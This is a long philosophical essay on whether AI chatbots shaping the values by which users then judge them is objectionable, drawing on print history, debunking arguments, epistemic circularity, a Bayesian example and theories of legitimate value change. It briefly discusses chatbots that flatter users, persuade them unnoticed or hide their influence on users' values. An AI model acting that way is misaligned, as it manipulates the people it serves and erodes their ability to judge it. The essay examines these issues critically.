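The argument that AI should be treated like print is easier to accept if the two are the same kind of technology. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that they are in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. In their view, large models let people use information that others have accumulated, as writing, print and internet search do. The models also condense and reorganize that information, as markets and bureaucracies do. A price, for example, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know. They think it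 is a mistake to regard large models mainly as intelligent agents.

Skeptics give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application. In their view, this person is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers. If so, much of what reaches the user came from other humans, which weakens the complaint that something non-human is shaping human values.

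Farrell and his co-authors do not discuss whether people judge AI by values it helped to form, so their classification supports the skeptic's comparison without showing that the circle is harmless. They also think that viewing the models as cultural technologies implies larger potential effects, and that earlier worries about misinformation, cultural uniformity and concentrated power were justified. Editors, peer review and libel laws eventually limited the damage print could do, but Farrell and his co-authors say such institutions came about only because people worked hard for them over a long time. A skeptic who cites print as a precedent for AI should therefore expect AI to need similar work.

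Their paper dates from March 2025, and its most contestable claim is that the models are not agents. The more an AI system pursues goals by itself, the less it resembles a book. Skeptics would do better to compare such a system with a teacher. Teachers are agents, and their pupils often judge them, years later, by standards they learned in class.

### The charge of bias toward the present

Skeptics can also suggest that people mind circularity more in AI than in print because they grew up with print. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. In one study they cite, Californian electricity customers were asked to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who already had very reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable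 service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3% chose to keep their service, and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. Differences in taste are unlikely to explain why similar majorities in both groups preferred what they already had.

Bostrom and Ord, writing about technologies that might raise human intelligence, suggest that anyone who thinks more intelligence would have bad consequences should consider whether less would have good ones. Someone who thinks both changes would be bad is claiming that the present level is about the best available. LessWrong's *reversal test* page quotes their reasoning that only a few of the many possible levels could be best in this way, so anyone who thinks the actual level is one of them needs to give a reason. The page also applies the test to the length of human life.

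Someone might think society would be worse off if communication technology influenced people's values more than it does now. If she also thinks it would be worse off with less influence, because people read half as many novels and watched half as much news, she needs to explain why today's amount is about right.

She may well have one. People have had centuries to build schools, laws and habits of reading around print, but only a few years to build anything around chatbots. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often meet the challenge in ways like this. Clarke (2016) argues that they overlooked another way to meet it, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought.

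The test has two further limits. Someone who would welcome less technological influence on values passes it easily, because she is not defending the present amount. Bostrom and Ord also deal only with consequences and explicitly leave open whether some actions are wrong regardless of their results. Failing the test would therefore suggest bias in someone's forecast of what AI will do to society, but it would not count against the claim that the loop is wrong in itself.

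The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar but broader charge. He thinks that much of the fear of AI is fear that future people, or the machines that succeed them, will have different values from ours, as people in every age have differed from their ancestors. *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Hanson, 2023) describes a fear that if technical and social change continues indefinitely, civilization may end up somewhere we would not want to be. That fear would make sense even without AI. Hanson has also written that he sees no reason for people who worry about drifting values to focus on AI, since human culture can already produce an enormous range of values. He allows that AI may come with faster change, which could make the drift worse for some.

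In a conversation in Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson asks for a specific example of a worrying change in values. The answer is AIs that just want to make a profit. Hanson points out that people already want to make a profit.

Hanson's reply overlooks that most people who want a profit also want other things, such as time with their children. A mind that wanted only profit would be a much bigger departure from present values. His argument is also often about what AIs themselves will want. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a recent book that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Hanson paraphrases them as holding that knowing how training produced a mind reveals little about what it will want in other circumstances. Someone could agree with them about AIs and not object to chatbots changing human values,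 or disagree with them and still object.

Hanson is also uneasy about changing values. On The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*), he says that the side that wins a fight over values celebrates the outcome, and he wonders how much to trust that celebration. So he agrees with the skeptics only that AI did not create the problem.

### Does the argument prove too much?

A cult leader could use the precedent argument to defend himself. He could say that every family, school and church teaches people some of the values by which they judge it, so nobody can fault him for teaching his followers values by which they judge him. If the argument excuses him, it must contain a mistake.

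Skeptics can best answer the objection by granting that people would judge AI by values it had helped shape, and replying that this circularity does very little to show that co-evolution is objectionable. Cult members judge their cult by what it has taught them, but music students do the same with their conservatory. It teaches them to hear differences in playing that they could not hear before, and they then use their trained ears to judge it. If circularity alone condemned the cult, it would condemn the conservatory as well. People object to the cult leader because he lies to his followers, cuts them off from their families and punishes those who leave. If he stopped, his group would look much more like an ordinary congregation, even though its members would still judge it by what it had taught them.

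But the circle does seem to do some harm in the cult. Followers who have adopted the leader's standards may no longer see their isolation as harmful, so they are less likely to end it. In *The Additive Fallacy* (1988), Shelly Kagan argued that a factor can make a difference in one setting and none in another, because factors do not simply add up. Philosophers often overlook this when they compare two cases to find out how much a factor matters, then assume it matters equally everywhere. Circularity might therefore be a serious problem in a cult even if it is harmless in a conservatory.

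This is a good reason to doubt a broad reading of the argument that like cases should be treated alike. The example of print doesn't prove that circularity will add nothing to whatever else is wrong with AI, but it can still refute the claim that circularity is a defect in itself, because that claim has to hold in every setting, including the conservatory.

### From accepted to acceptable

People also came to accept many things that they should have rejected. Van de Poel distinguishes social acceptance of a technology from its moral acceptability. He says that a change of values may be progress, regress or morally neutral, or that people may not know enough to judge it. Explaining a change is different from judging it, so skeptics cannot treat the success of print as proof that print was good for people, just as critics could not dismiss AI's influence merely because of its origin.

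Skeptics can accept that a technology sometimes makes its users' values worse. Printed guides to finding and trying witches probably did this to some readers. The change was bad because of what those readers came to believe and what they did to their neighbors. If it also led some of them to think more highly of printed books, that does not seem to make the change any worse.

A more determined critic could condemn the older media too. Tsjalling Swierstra and Arie Rip describe this move in *Nano-ethics as NEST-ethics* (2007), which catalogues arguments that recur in debates about new technologies. Promoters usually begin by calling a technology revolutionary, because novelty attracts money and allies. Critics reply that nobody knows what something so new will do. The promoters then say that it is not very new. For instance, farmers have always modified animals by breeding them, and writing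 already let people store their thoughts outside their heads. People accept those practices, the promoters argue, so they should accept the new technology too.

Swierstra and Rip point out that critics can reverse this argument. If toxic nanotubes are a worry, perhaps people should worry more about the fine dust in exhaust fumes. If cloning farm animals treats living things as commodities, perhaps factory farming does too. Similarly, someone troubled by AI's role in forming the standards for judging it could decide that television's role was troubling all along. To be consistent, that person must treat the two alike, but can approve of both or neither.

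The skeptic's best reply is that a critic who objects to circularity alone would have to condemn a great deal else. Parents, schools, languages and law books all help to form the standards by which people judge them. The critic may even have learned from law books that a judge should be independent of the case before her. The critic could say that all such influence is regrettable, even if nobody can avoid it. But that is hard to maintain in the case of the right to be forgotten. People used the internet, learned that permanent records could ruin lives, and judged the internet by what they had learned. The ruined careers were regrettable, but it is hard to say what was regrettable about the circularity.

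Swierstra and Rip treat appeals to precedent as moves in a contest, chosen partly for their effect, and do not try to show that they are bad arguments. If a company tells investors that its model will change everything and tells regulators that it is just another printing press, listeners should be suspicious. But the company's motives do not make its appeal to precedent invalid, and a skeptic with nothing to sell could make the same argument.

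Swierstra and Rip list a separate argument from habituation, which holds that people will stop objecting to a technology once they are used to it. Its supporters cite early fears of trains, the contraceptive pill and in vitro fertilization. Some promoters act on this prediction by waiting for the opposition to fade. This argument is much weaker than the precedent argument, because a developer who defended a chatbot by predicting that its users would come to approve of it would be relying on the chatbot's own influence to produce that approval. The skeptic should not use the habituation argument and does not need it, since the precedent argument does not depend on predicting what people will approve of.

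In a later paper, Swierstra names two mistakes people make when comparing present and future values. Moral presentism is favoring today's values just because they are today's, and moral futurism is assuming that later generations will see more clearly. He thinks people can avoid both by seeking out views that conflict with their own and being willing to learn from them, without needing a standpoint outside all moralities. The Dutch Embryo Act, which he and Rip mention, attempted something similar in practice. It banned the creation of embryos for research but required a review after five years to see whether moral views had changed. The ban stayed in force in the meantime, and the review requirement did not imply that a change of opinion would be enough to end it.

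## When does a circular standard stop being evidence?

Most users' approval of a chatbot is evidence that it is good only to the extent that they would have disapproved of a bad one. A smoke alarm that sounds constantly is no evidence of fire, even when the house is burning. Approval becomes just as useless if the chatbot has changed its users' standards so much that they would approve of it no matter what it was like. People who doubt that co-evolution is objectionable in itself can accept this, since a process can make approval poor evidence without being wrong.

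### A worked example

Suppose people with unaltered standards approve of a good system with probability 0.8 and of a bad one with probability 0.2. One person's approval is then four times as likely if the system is good as if it is bad. By Bayes' theorem, someone who started with even odds should now put the probability that the system is good at 0.8.

Now suppose the system has shaped a share s of its users so that they approve of it regardless, while the rest judge as before. The ratio becomes

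(s + 0.8(1 − s)) / (s + 0.2(1 − s))

| Share shaped (s) | Approval if good | Approval if bad | Ratio | Probability that it is good, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 92% | about 1.07 | about 52% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

When s is 0.9, hearing that a user approves of the system should hardly change anyone's mind about whether it is good, even though the user may well be right.

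Complaints are still evidence. In this example, only people with unaltered standards ever disapprove, so a complaint favors "bad" by 4 to 1 however large s is. But complaints become rarer as s grows, and a developer who looks only at the average rating will barely notice them.

A large survey could easily distinguish 98% approval from 92%, so a developer who knew s, the share of users the system had shaped, could still learn a lot. Usually nobody knows s. A bad system that had shaped 90% of its users would get 92% approval, but so would a good system that had shaped 60% of them, and surveying more users would not distinguish the two.

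Experiments can give a rough estimate of s. In the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, ChatGPT's reasoned advice for or against pushing made a difference of 43 percentage points in subjects' judgments. If nobody reacted against the advice, about 43% of subjects would have accepted whichever verdict ChatGPT gave. Setting s to 0.43 in the formula gives a ratio of about 1.6. This is only an illustration, because the subjects judged a single dilemma and did not say whether they approved of ChatGPT.

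The formula also assumes that shaped users would approve of a bad system too, which is often untrue. People shaped by the internet still used the right to be forgotten against it, for example. Suppose a system has shaped all its users, and they approve of it with probability 0.9 if it is good and 0.3 if it is bad. The standard is completely circular, but their approval is still evidence that the system is good, because it is three times as likely if the system is good as if it is bad.

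The conservatory is a harder example for skeptics. Students at a good one learn to hear faults in playing, including their teachers', while those at a bad one may never learn to hear what they are missing, so both groups may praise their school. Outsiders can tell the schools apart partly because juries and audiences that neither school trained also hear the graduates play.

### Consent after the fact

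Philosophers met this problem earlier in discussions of paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin described parental restrictions as a wager that the child will later see their wisdom. Donald VanDeVeer, in *Paternalistic Intervention* (1986), examined attempts to justify interventions by later consent. One difficulty is that the intervention may have produced the consent. If a clinic drugged a patient against her will, and the drug made her grateful for whatever had happened to her, she would thank the clinic whether or not the treatment had helped.

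A man who thanks his doctors for treating his delusions against his will is a harder case. The treatment caused his gratitude, but it did so by restoring his ability to think about what the doctors did, and he could have used that ability to condemn them. His thanks are therefore stronger evidence than hers.

In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), Joel Feinberg found a similar circle in upbringing. He considered parents who want to raise a child for her own good. If her good consists in fulfilling her interests, and her parents help to create those interests, they cannot use her good to decide which ones to create. The same child might become a contented believer after a strict religious upbringing or a contented scientist after a secular one. She might be glad of her upbringing in either case, so her gladness cannot show which would have been better.

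Feinberg answered the circularity by arguing that a child has talents and inclinations of her own from early on and gradually takes part in forming herself. He thought parents should keep her options open until she can choose among them. This would also make her later approval better evidence that her upbringing was good, because someone who has seen other ways of living and could have taken them up is more likely to reject a bad upbringing.

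### Debunking arguments

A debunking argument claims that a belief is unjustified because of how it was formed. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. A man believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that someone gave him a pill to make him believe it. The pill would have given him the belief whether or not it was true, so he no longer has a reason to hold it. But he would commit the genetic fallacy if he concluded from this that the belief is false.

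*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) applies this kind of reasoning to human values as a whole. Street argues that natural selection has influenced them enormously, because creatures inclined to protect their young left more descendants than those inclined to attack them. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that they should kill infants that were not their own, and people's considered moral judgments would probably differ too.

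Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. Realists have to say how natural selection was related to these truths. If it was unrelated to them, Street thinks, relying on it was like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. People could have arrived at true values only by luck. Realists might instead say that selection favored ancestors who could grasp moral truths. Street's simpler explanation is that valuing their children led people to look after them, which helped those people leave descendants whether or not the value was correct.

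She rejects realism and holds that what is valuable ultimately depends on people's attitudes. She does not conclude that most human values are mistaken, which she finds far-fetched. In her argument, she considers the reply that people can correct for evolution's influence by reflecting, as sailors can correct for the wind with a compass. She answers that people can assess some of their values only by relying on others, so if selection contaminated all of them, the values used to make the corrections would be contaminated too.

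A similar argument about AI would be less sweeping, at least for now. Most adults formed most of their values before they used a chatbot, so the woman with the ageing father can check her new view of what children owe their parents against values the chatbot has not influenced. The comparison with a drifting boat also fits AI less well. Developers train models on human writing and human ratings, so if people's values were already roughly right, the models should pick up some of what is right about them. But training for approval also favors flattery, which wins approval whether or not the advice is good.

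Rejecting realism, as Street does, does not commit someone to thinking that whatever people come to value is valuable, so AI could still lead people's values astray. On one antirealist view that Street describes, a person's reasons depend on the judgments they would hold in reflective equilibrium, which may differ from those they hold now. Dale and Saad give the example of a person who believes that wasting food is always wrong. If fully informed reflection would eliminate that belief, the belief is mistaken even on this kind of view.

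### How far debunking can go

Srinivasan (2015), in *The Archimedean Urge*, argues that it is hard to debunk some beliefs without debunking nearly all of them. Debunkers might use the principle that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. But a brain in a vat, fed the experiences of an ordinary life, would believe that it was not one. By this principle, nobody knows that she isn't a brain in a vat, and it seems to follow that nobody knows she has hands.

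The worked example resembles this principle, but it measures only how much a person's approval adds to other evidence. Srinivasan herself describes a woman, Mary, who tells the truth exactly half the time and says that Liz is in Hawaii. Mary's statement is no evidence of where Liz is, but anyone who has just seen Liz in Oxford still knows she isn't in Hawaii. Similarly, if someone trusts a chatbot's medical advice because patients who followed it recovered, learning that the chatbot's ratings are uninformative gives them no reason to trust it less.

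Srinivasan's main objection is that debunking arguments tend to defeat themselves. Debunkers rely on premises about evidence, luck and reliability. Philosophers disagree about these, probably in part because of where and when they studied. A debunker who rejects judgments merely because they depend on a person's background would have to reject her own premises too.

The cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that Tom's baby is a boy because one remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both explains the belief and supports it.

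Debunkers therefore need specific evidence that an unreliable process produced a belief. Srinivasan describes Charlotte, who sees a book that looks red on a laboratory table and then hears from her teacher that a red light is shining on it. Charlotte should stop trusting her eyes about the book's color, but she has no new reason to doubt her judgment of its size. Similarly, a user who learns that a chatbot tends to take her side in family quarrels has reason to discount her approval of its advice about her father, but not her approval of its recipes.

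For developers, such discounting raises the question of whose preferences to use as an alignment target. Dale and Saad suggest that preferences thoroughly shaped by hostility to outsiders might not be admissible if a debunking argument undermined that hostility. They write about evolution and do not discuss preferences shaped by AI. One could extend their reasoning to ratings from users whom an earlier model had influenced, but it would rarely justify discarding those ratings, because even at s = 0.5, approval is still slight evidence that a system is good.

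### Using a source to check itself

Philosophers call an argument epistemically circular if it defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that source. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, William Alston, who first used the term in this sense, argued that we can justify trusting perception, memory or reasoning only with such arguments. For example, people who test their eyesight with a chart rely on sight to read the chart. If circular support were always worthless, nobody would have grounds for believing that their senses were reliable.

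Asking a chatbot whether its moral advice is good still seems much worse than using our eyes to check our eyesight. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* offers a way to tell such cases apart. Using a crystal ball to confirm that it works is foolish, and trusting a witness solely because he says he is reliable is dogmatic. But a witness who testifies at length gives his listeners many chances to catch him contradicting himself or saying something absurd. If they listen critically and catch neither, they have some reason to believe him, because an unreliable witness would probably have done one or the other.

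On this account, circularity matters less than whether the source could have failed the test. *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* (2014) similarly argues, with qualifications, that people who let a doubtful source judge how reliable it is are not making a special kind of mistake. This helps the skeptic, because if a chatbot is untrustworthy about families, its opinion of its own family advice is poor evidence for the same reason as everything else it says about families.

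Michael Bergmann also defends some circular beliefs, but according to *Epistemic circularity squared* (2006), he concedes that they cannot answer a person's doubts about her own faculties. He thinks people do not have such doubts, but many people do have doubts about AI, and the experiments on flattery and persuasion give them good reason to. Someone who already suspects that a chatbot has changed her standards cannot settle the matter by applying those standards. The philosopher Patrick Bondy thinks that both Alston's and Bergmann's defenses face important difficulties.

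Demanding independent confirmation of every value would be too strict, though. Srinivasan imagines discovering that a friend, whose judgment has always seemed as good as her own, thinks homosexuality is immoral. She finds it plausible to conclude that his judgment is impaired on this question, even though the only reason to think so is that homosexuality is not immoral. This seems right, but a cult member could dismiss his worried sister in the same way, and his confidence would not help anyone find out whether the cult had distorted his judgment.

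### Is approval of print tainted too?

Critics can turn this reasoning against the precedent argument. The people who now approve of print are readers, and print helped to form their schools, laws and religions. If print had made human values worse, its readers might well approve of it anyway. In the terms of the worked example, s would be close to 1, and their approval would provide almost no evidence.

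This is a strong objection to using people's near-universal approval of print as evidence that it turned out well. It is weaker against the precedent argument, which requires only that circularity did not by itself make print objectionable. Skeptics can support that claim with cases such as the right to be forgotten, without relying on how many people approve of print.

A critic might object that print also shaped the people who find those cases convincing. But print shaped the critic too, and perhaps also her ideal of a reader who makes up her own mind. If she dismisses every judgment that print may have influenced, she has to dismiss her own objection, so her argument is self-defeating in the way Srinivasan describes.

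People can all be in the same position and still judge unreliably. Srinivasan warns that a self-defeating argument can still expose a problem in its audience's beliefs. Readers' approval is poor evidence that print was good for human values, though that doesn't suggest print was bad for them. Skeptics can therefore still make their narrow claim about circularity, but they can't use the more reassuring argument that people worried about print, it went well, and AI probably will too.

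Some better evidence about print comes from people it had influenced less. Johannes Trithemius, a German abbot, wrote *In Praise of Scribes* in 1492, when printing in Europe was about forty years old. He urged monks to go on copying books by hand, partly because he thought the work was good for their souls. He also said writing on parchment would last a thousand years, and doubted that printed paper would last two hundred. Many paper books from his time are still readable, so he was wrong about paper. His claim about souls is much harder to check, and modern readers who find it quaint may be judging it by standards that print helped to form.

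### How to get better evidence

To find out whether AI has improved or distorted people's standards, researchers could consult people it has influenced less. They could randomly assign some volunteers to go without chatbots for a year, then ask them and regular users to judge the same advice without knowing where it came from. If regular users approved of much more of the bad advice, the gap would help estimate s. But the researchers would need another way to identify bad advice, and regular users may have learned something from experience that the others missed.

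Approval from inexperienced people can also be weak evidence. Suppose people who have never used a chatbot approve of a good system with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.4, because they don't know what to look for. Their approval then favors "good" by only 1.5 to 1, which is no stronger than the evidence from experienced users' approval when the system has shaped half of them.

A panel of judges is more useful if its members are unlikely to make the same mistake. Dale and Saad apply this idea to AI systems that might change their own values in response to a debunking argument. They propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks that could act only when most or all of its members agreed, in the hope that no single argument would mislead them all. In their simplest version, developers fine-tune three copies of GPT-4 to hold different moral views. These copies would be a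 poor panel for deciding whether GPT-4 had distorted its users' values, since all three might share the distortion. Models with different designs and training data, which Dale and Saad also suggest, would be better, and people with little exposure to any of these models would be better still.

Judges exposed to the system can also use standards it has not changed. The woman cared whether her father was eating properly and whether he had fallen again long before she asked a chatbot about him, and she still does. If he is doing worse on both counts, her satisfaction with the advice should not reassure her. She could also write down what she would count as bad advice before she asks the chatbot anything. But an older standard is not always better. For example, a person who has come to oppose slavery should not change her mind because she used to approve of it.

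Predictions are useful because they can fail even when everyone wants them to succeed. If the chatbot tells the woman that her brother will help more once she stops doing everything herself, she will soon find out whether he does. Srinivasan quotes the philosopher Jonathan Weinberg, who says that the judgments of chess masters and medical diagnosticians usually have a great deal of outside corroboration. He thinks philosophers' intuitions lack it. Values are in a similar position, because no event could show by itself that a daughter should give her own needs more weight.

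But people usually support such views with factual claims that can turn out to be false, such as that carers who never rest become ill, or that an old man will be happier with a professional nurse than with a resentful daughter. The woman should decide beforehand what result would count against these claims. If, under her new standard, she counts every missed visit to her father as healthy progress, a prediction that things will improve can hardly fail.

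## If not the circle, what makes a change of values wrong?

A cult and a conservatory both teach people the standards by which those people later judge them, so this circle can't be what is wrong with the cult. The problem may be how its members' values changed. Nora Ammann's *Premise one* (2023), the first in a series of posts on AI alignment, argues that human values are malleable. Her next post argues that some changes of values are legitimate and others are not, depending on how they come about. She took the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes an institution's procedures rather than the quality of its decisions.

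### How the change came about

Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Jazz bores Daniel at first, and he sleeps through part of a concert he attends with a friend who adores it. But he suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, until he loves jazz as much as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no particular view of jazz until a recommendation algorithm starts offering videos about it. Within weeks, Finley is reading books on jazz and going to concerts.

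If Elsa's change is objectionable and Daniel's is not, Ammann suggests the reason is how far they directed the change themselves and whether they could have corrected its course along the way. The reason can't be what they came to value, because all three end up with the same value. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have gone to her first meeting freely, but the cult's methods then left her little say. Finley falls in between. Nobody forced Finley to watch anything, but Finley didn't go looking for jazz either, and the algorithm made money for the company and may have encouraged compulsive viewing.

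The woman with the ageing father is closer to Finley than to Daniel. She chose to use the chatbot and could have closed it at any time. But she wanted to know what to do about her father, and did not set out to revise her view of what children owe their parents. If she never noticed that view shifting, she had no chance to correct the shift.

Commenters on Ammann's post found cases that her test handles less well. One pointed out that people absorb the values of almost any group they join, at first as a mask and later sincerely, and saw nothing wrong with that, even though hardly anyone directs the process. The same reader considered whether physically interfering with someone's brain is what makes a change wrong. Driving an iron rod through a person's skull would be a bad way to change his values, but antidepressants can change values too, and many depressed people are glad to take them.

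The reader also imagined a pill that comes with a million dollars and makes whoever takes it 1% more like a mass murderer. Each pill also makes them slightly more willing to take another. They choose every pill themselves and can stop whenever they want, but eventually they no longer want to. By Ammann's test, there is little wrong with any single step, yet the sequence makes them much more like a mass murderer. A user whose values shift slightly with each voluntary conversation could be in a similar position, though usually with much less at stake.

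Another reader thought a change could be acceptable even if the person couldn't stop it, and compared it to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. Ammann saw the appeal of this but doubted that anyone knows what their ideal, fully informed self would approve of. She accepts that her test would rule out some good changes. For example, it would generally forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful. She calls the account a starting point and wants to try applying it to parenting and education.

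Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, helps explain what Daniel does that Finley does not. She begins with a puzzle adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a person's new value follows from values she already has, she is only working out the implications of who she was, but if it doesn't, the change seems to be something that happened to her. Approving of the new value does not solve the puzzle, because she has to approve of it on the basis of values she already holds. Callard answers that people like Daniel, whom she calls aspirants, are guided by the person they are trying to become, whom they understand poorly at first and better as they go on. Parents, teachers and lovers can have enormous effects on aspirants, but in Callard's view they usually "assist, rather than substitute for" the aspirant's own activity.

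A chatbot could assist someone in this way too. But Callard may have described an unusual way of acquiring values. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of her book, objects that her aspirants respect their pursuits intellectually but have no actual desire to engage in them. Plenty of people love music because a flatmate kept playing good records. If people typically acquire values like this, a test modelled on Daniel will cast doubt on a large part of what they value.

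Requiring informed consent before a change of values would also be too strict. The philosopher L. A. Paul points out that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives her example of durian, a fruit whose taste nobody can learn from descriptions. Some experiences also change what a person cares about most, and Paul calls an experience that does both transformative. Standard examples are falling in love, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* mentions, and having a child. Prospective parents cannot know what they will value afterwards, and it is unclear whether they should decide by their present values or their future ones. Even so, hardly anyone concludes that parents' new values are illegitimate.

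Daniel doesn't know what loving jazz will be like either, but he can find out gradually and stop if it goes badly. *Aspiration*, another review of Callard's book, in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains that philosophers of transformative experience tend to picture a single decision, after which the change unfolds by itself, while Callard pictures a long activity. If she is right about cases like Daniel's, being able to correct course can partly make up for being unable to give informed consent. This helps parents less, because they can't turn back once they have a child.

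John Christman proposed a historical test of autonomy in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Mele quotes its conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her self-reflection must be at least minimally rational.

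The second half of the first condition matters for chatbots because users may pay no attention to what is happening to them. Teng and colleagues found that people rated a persuasive chatbot and a neutral one as similarly convincing. To apply Christman's test to the woman, we could imagine showing her all her conversations in order and asking whether she minds how her view of her father changed. If she is appalled, the new standard fails the test. If she is content, that may not settle the matter, because she may be judging the conversations by the standard they gave her. Christman's conditions clearly exclude a drug that makes her unable to reflect, but it is less clear that they exclude an influence that leaves her able to reflect but changes the values she reflects with. One remedy is to ask what she would have said at each stage, by the values she held then, though her earlier values might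 have been worse.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses people who stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive, and distinguishes them from those of someone who deliberately trains herself to be content with what is available. Suppose a man's friends move away, he spends his evenings talking to a chatbot, and he comes to think that friendship is overrated. He has what he wants, but only because he has stopped wanting something he lost. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that help produce the preferences they satisfy. It argues that satisfying such a preference is not equivalent to the flourishing that comes with a commitment a person has thought through and can still revise.

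Elster's account suggests a test. If the man's friends move back and he wants to see them again, his low opinion of friendship was probably sour grapes. If he still prefers the chatbot, he may have learned something about himself, or he may have lost his taste for company and be worse off for it.

Some researchers would limit how much an AI system may change people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing a person's preferences after using a system with what they would have been under some baseline, such as lessons from a human tutor. Developers would cap both the total difference over a period and the change at any one step. Such caps might prevent some of the worst cases, but they don't explain what makes those cases wrong. Daniel and Elsa both go from indifference to love, and if they take the same number of weeks, the caps apply equally to both.

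Co-evolution is not wrong in itself on any of these accounts. Imagine Daniel asks a chatbot to help him understand jazz. It suggests recordings, tells him what to listen for and disagrees with him when he is being lazy. He comes to love jazz, looks back over the conversations and is happy with how they went. He then gives the chatbot high ratings, which help train its successor to teach other people in the same way. His values have changed, the AI has changed in response to them, and he has judged it by a standard it helped to form. He also directed the change and could have stopped it. If the training harms nobody else, Ammann, Callard and Christman give us no reason to object. They do give us reasons to object to a system that hides its influence or discourages users from reflecting. Ammann also thinks it can be wrong for AI to prevent legitimate changes.

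### Who has power over whom

C. S. Lewis thought the wrong lay in one group's power over another. In *The Abolition of Man*, first given as lectures in 1943, he argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really some people's power over others. His examples were the airplane, the radio and contraception. A radio also makes its owner a target for propaganda. Contraception used for selective breeding would let one generation decide what later ones were like without asking them.

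Every generation influences the next and resists the one before. Lewis imagined a generation that mastered eugenics and psychology so completely that it could make its descendants whatever it pleased. Those descendants might have wonderful machines, but their ancestors would have decided in advance how they would use the machines. In practice, he thought, a few hundred people, whom he called the Conditioners, would rule billions.

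Teachers have always tried to form their pupils' values, but Lewis thought the Conditioners would differ from earlier teachers in two ways. First, they would be far more successful, whereas the educational schemes of Plato and Locke had met resistance from real mothers and real children. Second, they would recognize no standard above their own wishes, whereas earlier teachers passed on a morality that they believed bound them as much as their pupils. Lewis compared the earlier teachers to old birds teaching young birds to fly, and the Conditioners to a poultry-keeper who raises birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

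Circularity comes up in Lewis's account too, but as a problem for the Conditioners, who have to choose which idea of goodness to produce in other people. They cannot use an idea of goodness to choose, because every such idea is among the options. "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge," Lewis wrote. He concluded that they would act on whatever impulse happened to be strongest.

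In *What does it take to avoid tyranny towards to the future?*, Carlsmith (2024) replies that people can judge their values by those same values without being confused. Someone with the power to make everyone love suffering can refuse because she cares about joy and does not want a world full of suffering. She is then using her love of joy to judge whether to keep it, but Carlsmith thinks that anyone who has to choose without an outside authority is in this position, as Neurath's sailors were.

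Carlsmith also thinks Lewis counts too many things as tyranny. Lewis believed in an objective morality, but if there is none, his reasoning makes a tyrant of every parent who teaches a child to share, because the parent can appeal only to her own preferences. She can't appeal to the child's real values instead, because a small child doesn't have settled ones. Carlsmith describes children as partly clay, and thinks adults are too, because friends, lovers and artists continue to shape each other.

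This complicates attempts to measure AI's influence. When Sharma and colleagues looked for distorted value judgments in conversations with Claude, they defined them as changes that do not reflect the user's authentic values. That definition works well for a person who has long cared about forests and then talks herself out of it under pressure. It is harder to apply to a nineteen-year-old who is still deciding what he owes his parents, because there may be no fact yet about which answer is authentic.

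Carlsmith separates changing a person's values from influencing which people will exist. Secretly altering Alice's brain so that she loves joy instead of paperclips would wrong her. If nobody existed yet, creating Bob, who loves joy, rather than Alice would not override anything Bob wanted. Bob would also be as free as anyone else. He could deliberate for as long as he liked, and his choice would be his own even though his creator had predicted it. A creator could still be a tyrant, for example by filling the world with happy, loyal copies of himself.

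Today's chatbot users are more like Alice, because they already have values that an AI's influence could override. Children who grow up with chatbots fall somewhere between the two. They exist and have wishes of their own, but many of their values will be new rather than replacements for old ones.

Carlsmith thinks that when an interaction might change the values of people who already exist, it matters whether they understood it, agreed to it and were free to refuse. He is happy for people to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons directly, as developers adjust a model's parameters in training. He thinks the method would still matter if one set of values were objectively correct, because it would be wrong to brainwash people even into the truth. He admits that he has no systematic theory of which influences are acceptable, but his examples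 fit Ammann's test.

Lewis's argument does not fit co-evolution exactly, because his Conditioners influence later people without being influenced by them, whereas in co-evolution users have some influence on what influences them. Those users may still have little control. A poultry-keeper responds to his birds by buying the feed that makes them lay, but they have no say in what he wants from them. A company that adjusts its chatbot to whatever keeps people subscribed responds to its users in much the same way. A company that trains its chatbot to be honest because it thinks honesty is good, and holds itself to the same standard, is more like Lewis's old birds.

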